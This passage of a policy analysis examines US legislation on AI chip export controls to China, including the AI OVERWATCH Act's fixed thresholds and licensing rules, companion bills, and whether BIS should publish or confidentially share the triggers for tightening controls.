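The *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), the measure closest to becoming law, would keep the thresholds fixed. Jim Banks, a Republican senator, introduced the Senate version on April 30, 2026, with Elizabeth Warren among the cosponsors. That version would require BIS to deny every licence for a chip with a TPP of 21,000 or more, or with a performance density of 21 or more and a TPP of at least 1,600. For chips first marketed after January 1, 2026, the ban would start at a TPP of 4,800, or lower for dense chips.

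The H200's density is about 19.4 (15,832 ÷ 814), so BIS could still license it, but the B200 would be banned. The bill would also require a licence for chips with memory bandwidth of 1,400 gigabytes per second, link bandwidth of 1,100, or 1,700 for the two combined. Intel gave its Chinese customers the same figures in April 2025, so Congress would be publishing a limit that BIS has never put in its regulations.

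For each licence, BIS would have to send two committees of Congress the application and its supporting analysis at least 30 days before approval. It would also have to certify, among other things, that the sale would not reduce the supply of chips to Americans or harm the American lead in installed computing power. Existing licences would end, and BIS would deny all new applications until two weeks after the Commerce Department had submitted a strategy for winning the AI race. The Senate text sets no deadline for that strategy.

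According to PolicyRisk's *AI OVERWATCH Act*, BIS could not change the bill's technical limits until 24 months after the strategy, or 18 months in the House version. The bill sets no measurement that would prompt a change after that. The freeze would stop a president from trading away the ban on Blackwell chips at a summit, but it could also leave an error in place for a year and a half or more. By comparison, BIS took 45 days to correct the numbers in its December 2024 definition of an advanced memory factory. BIS could still tighten its own regulations during the freeze, so the freeze would mainly prevent loosening.

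*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by December 3, 2026, House and Senate leaders had agreed to put the bill and two others in the annual defence package, and that Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had given the last approval needed. The article describes a ban on Blackwell-class chips lasting at least 18 months. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) cites a Politico report that Scott had not previously signalled support. Leaders expected to release the package within days, and Congress had not yet voted on it.

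The Chip Security Act, one of the companion bills, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory checks for exported chips. These measures could supply the data on smuggling that a trigger would need. The MATCH Act, on chipmaking tools, gives allied governments 150 days to align their controls. In 2022 Estevez had a deadline in mind for the same allies but did not disclose it. With a public deadline, the Dutch and Japanese governments know how long they have to negotiate, and American toolmakers can see when it has passed.

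A fourth bill, the *Semiconductor Controls Effectiveness Act of 2026*, would give the State Department's intelligence bureau 360 days to report publicly on the original purpose and effects of each American chip control on China, and on whether it has worked. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 43 to 0 in April, according to LegiList, and its sponsor, Greg Stanton, also offered it as an amendment to the House defence bill. The bureau is outside BIS, and it would have to address the question that GAO's 2024 study left out. But the bill calls for only one report, and no rule would change if the report found that a control had failed.

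Michael McCaul's bill on is-informed letters uses an expiry date instead. Officials would have to decide after 60 days whether to keep the restriction, but they could do that without gathering evidence about what it had achieved.

### Whether to publish the triggers

The usual argument for publishing the conditions for a rule change in advance is that it makes the rules more predictable, which can save companies money. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge on H20 stock and materials when the government restricted the chip. If BIS had announced in October 2023 that it would control any chip that ran a standard language model faster for a single user than an H100 does, Nvidia would have known not to build the H20, whose specifications appeared three weeks later and met that condition. Samsung could also have planned its memory production if BIS had said what would trigger a memory control.

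Published triggers also make reversals visible. In July 2025 officials could give four different reasons for releasing the H20 because they had never said what would justify it. With a criterion on record, they would have had to show that the chip met it or admit that they were setting it aside in exchange for something else, such as magnets. A president might still make that trade, and might be right to, but the public would know the original security judgment. Officials who want freedom to bargain will see this as a drawback.

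Chip designers already know the thresholds, as the H20 showed, so publishing a trigger tells them only what would make a threshold move. The usual objection is that publication shows them how to stay just inside the rules, but how much harm it does depends on what the trigger measures. To design around the imaginary rule for the H20, Nvidia would have had to make a chip no better than an H100 at running models, which was the purpose of the rule. A trigger based on link speed or TPP alone can be satisfied without making the chip much less useful.

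Announcing a coming restriction can also start a rush to buy. BIS gave 29 days' notice of its memory control, and buyers who could see that a public trigger was close to being met could have several months. BIS could reduce the incentive to rush by making the control take effect on the day the trigger is met and applying it to undelivered orders, but this would remove some of the predictability that the trigger was meant to provide.

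Such rules also require officials to know the facts in time. Moolenaar's letter relies on a yearly intelligence assessment of Chinese production. That may be often enough for chip factories, which take years to build, but it would be much too slow for a chip redesigned as quickly as the H20. Beijing can also hide or exaggerate production figures. The computer controls of the 1990s suggest that officials can usually find out what is on sale, but have much more trouble establishing what a foreign military could do with it.

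Some kinds of trigger could still work despite these problems. BIS could publish a commitment to decide whether to restrict any data-centre chip made for China within 60 days of an American company starting to sell it, and to give its reasons either way. The company could not hide the sales for long, and officials would not have to predict which specification the next designer will exploit. This commitment would be more precise than Raimondo's promise to act "the very next day", and it would leave enough time to test the chip.

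### Criteria that only Congress sees

Officials who fear that publishing their trigger values would help smugglers or Beijing could give the values to Congress in confidence. The SCALE Act provides for a classified annex to its published measures, and the AI OVERWATCH Act would give committees the analysis behind each licence. BIS could go further and give Congress its criteria before any application arrives. GAO could then check later decisions against those criteria, much as it checked the computer thresholds.

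This would not make the rules more predictable for companies, and foreign governments would have to trust Washington that a standard existed. But it would prevent officials from inventing the standard after the decision. BIS could also publish the quantity it tracks and the date of each review, and withhold only the value that would prompt action. If the quantity were a customs figure such as shipments of GPU servers from Malaysia, smugglers would know that BIS was tracking those shipments but not how much they could move before it responded.

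The trigger values may not stay secret, however. The House Foreign Affairs Committee has already published BIS's licence records for the H200, and a future chairman could publish these values too. BIS should therefore choose criteria that would still work if Nvidia and the Chinese government read them.
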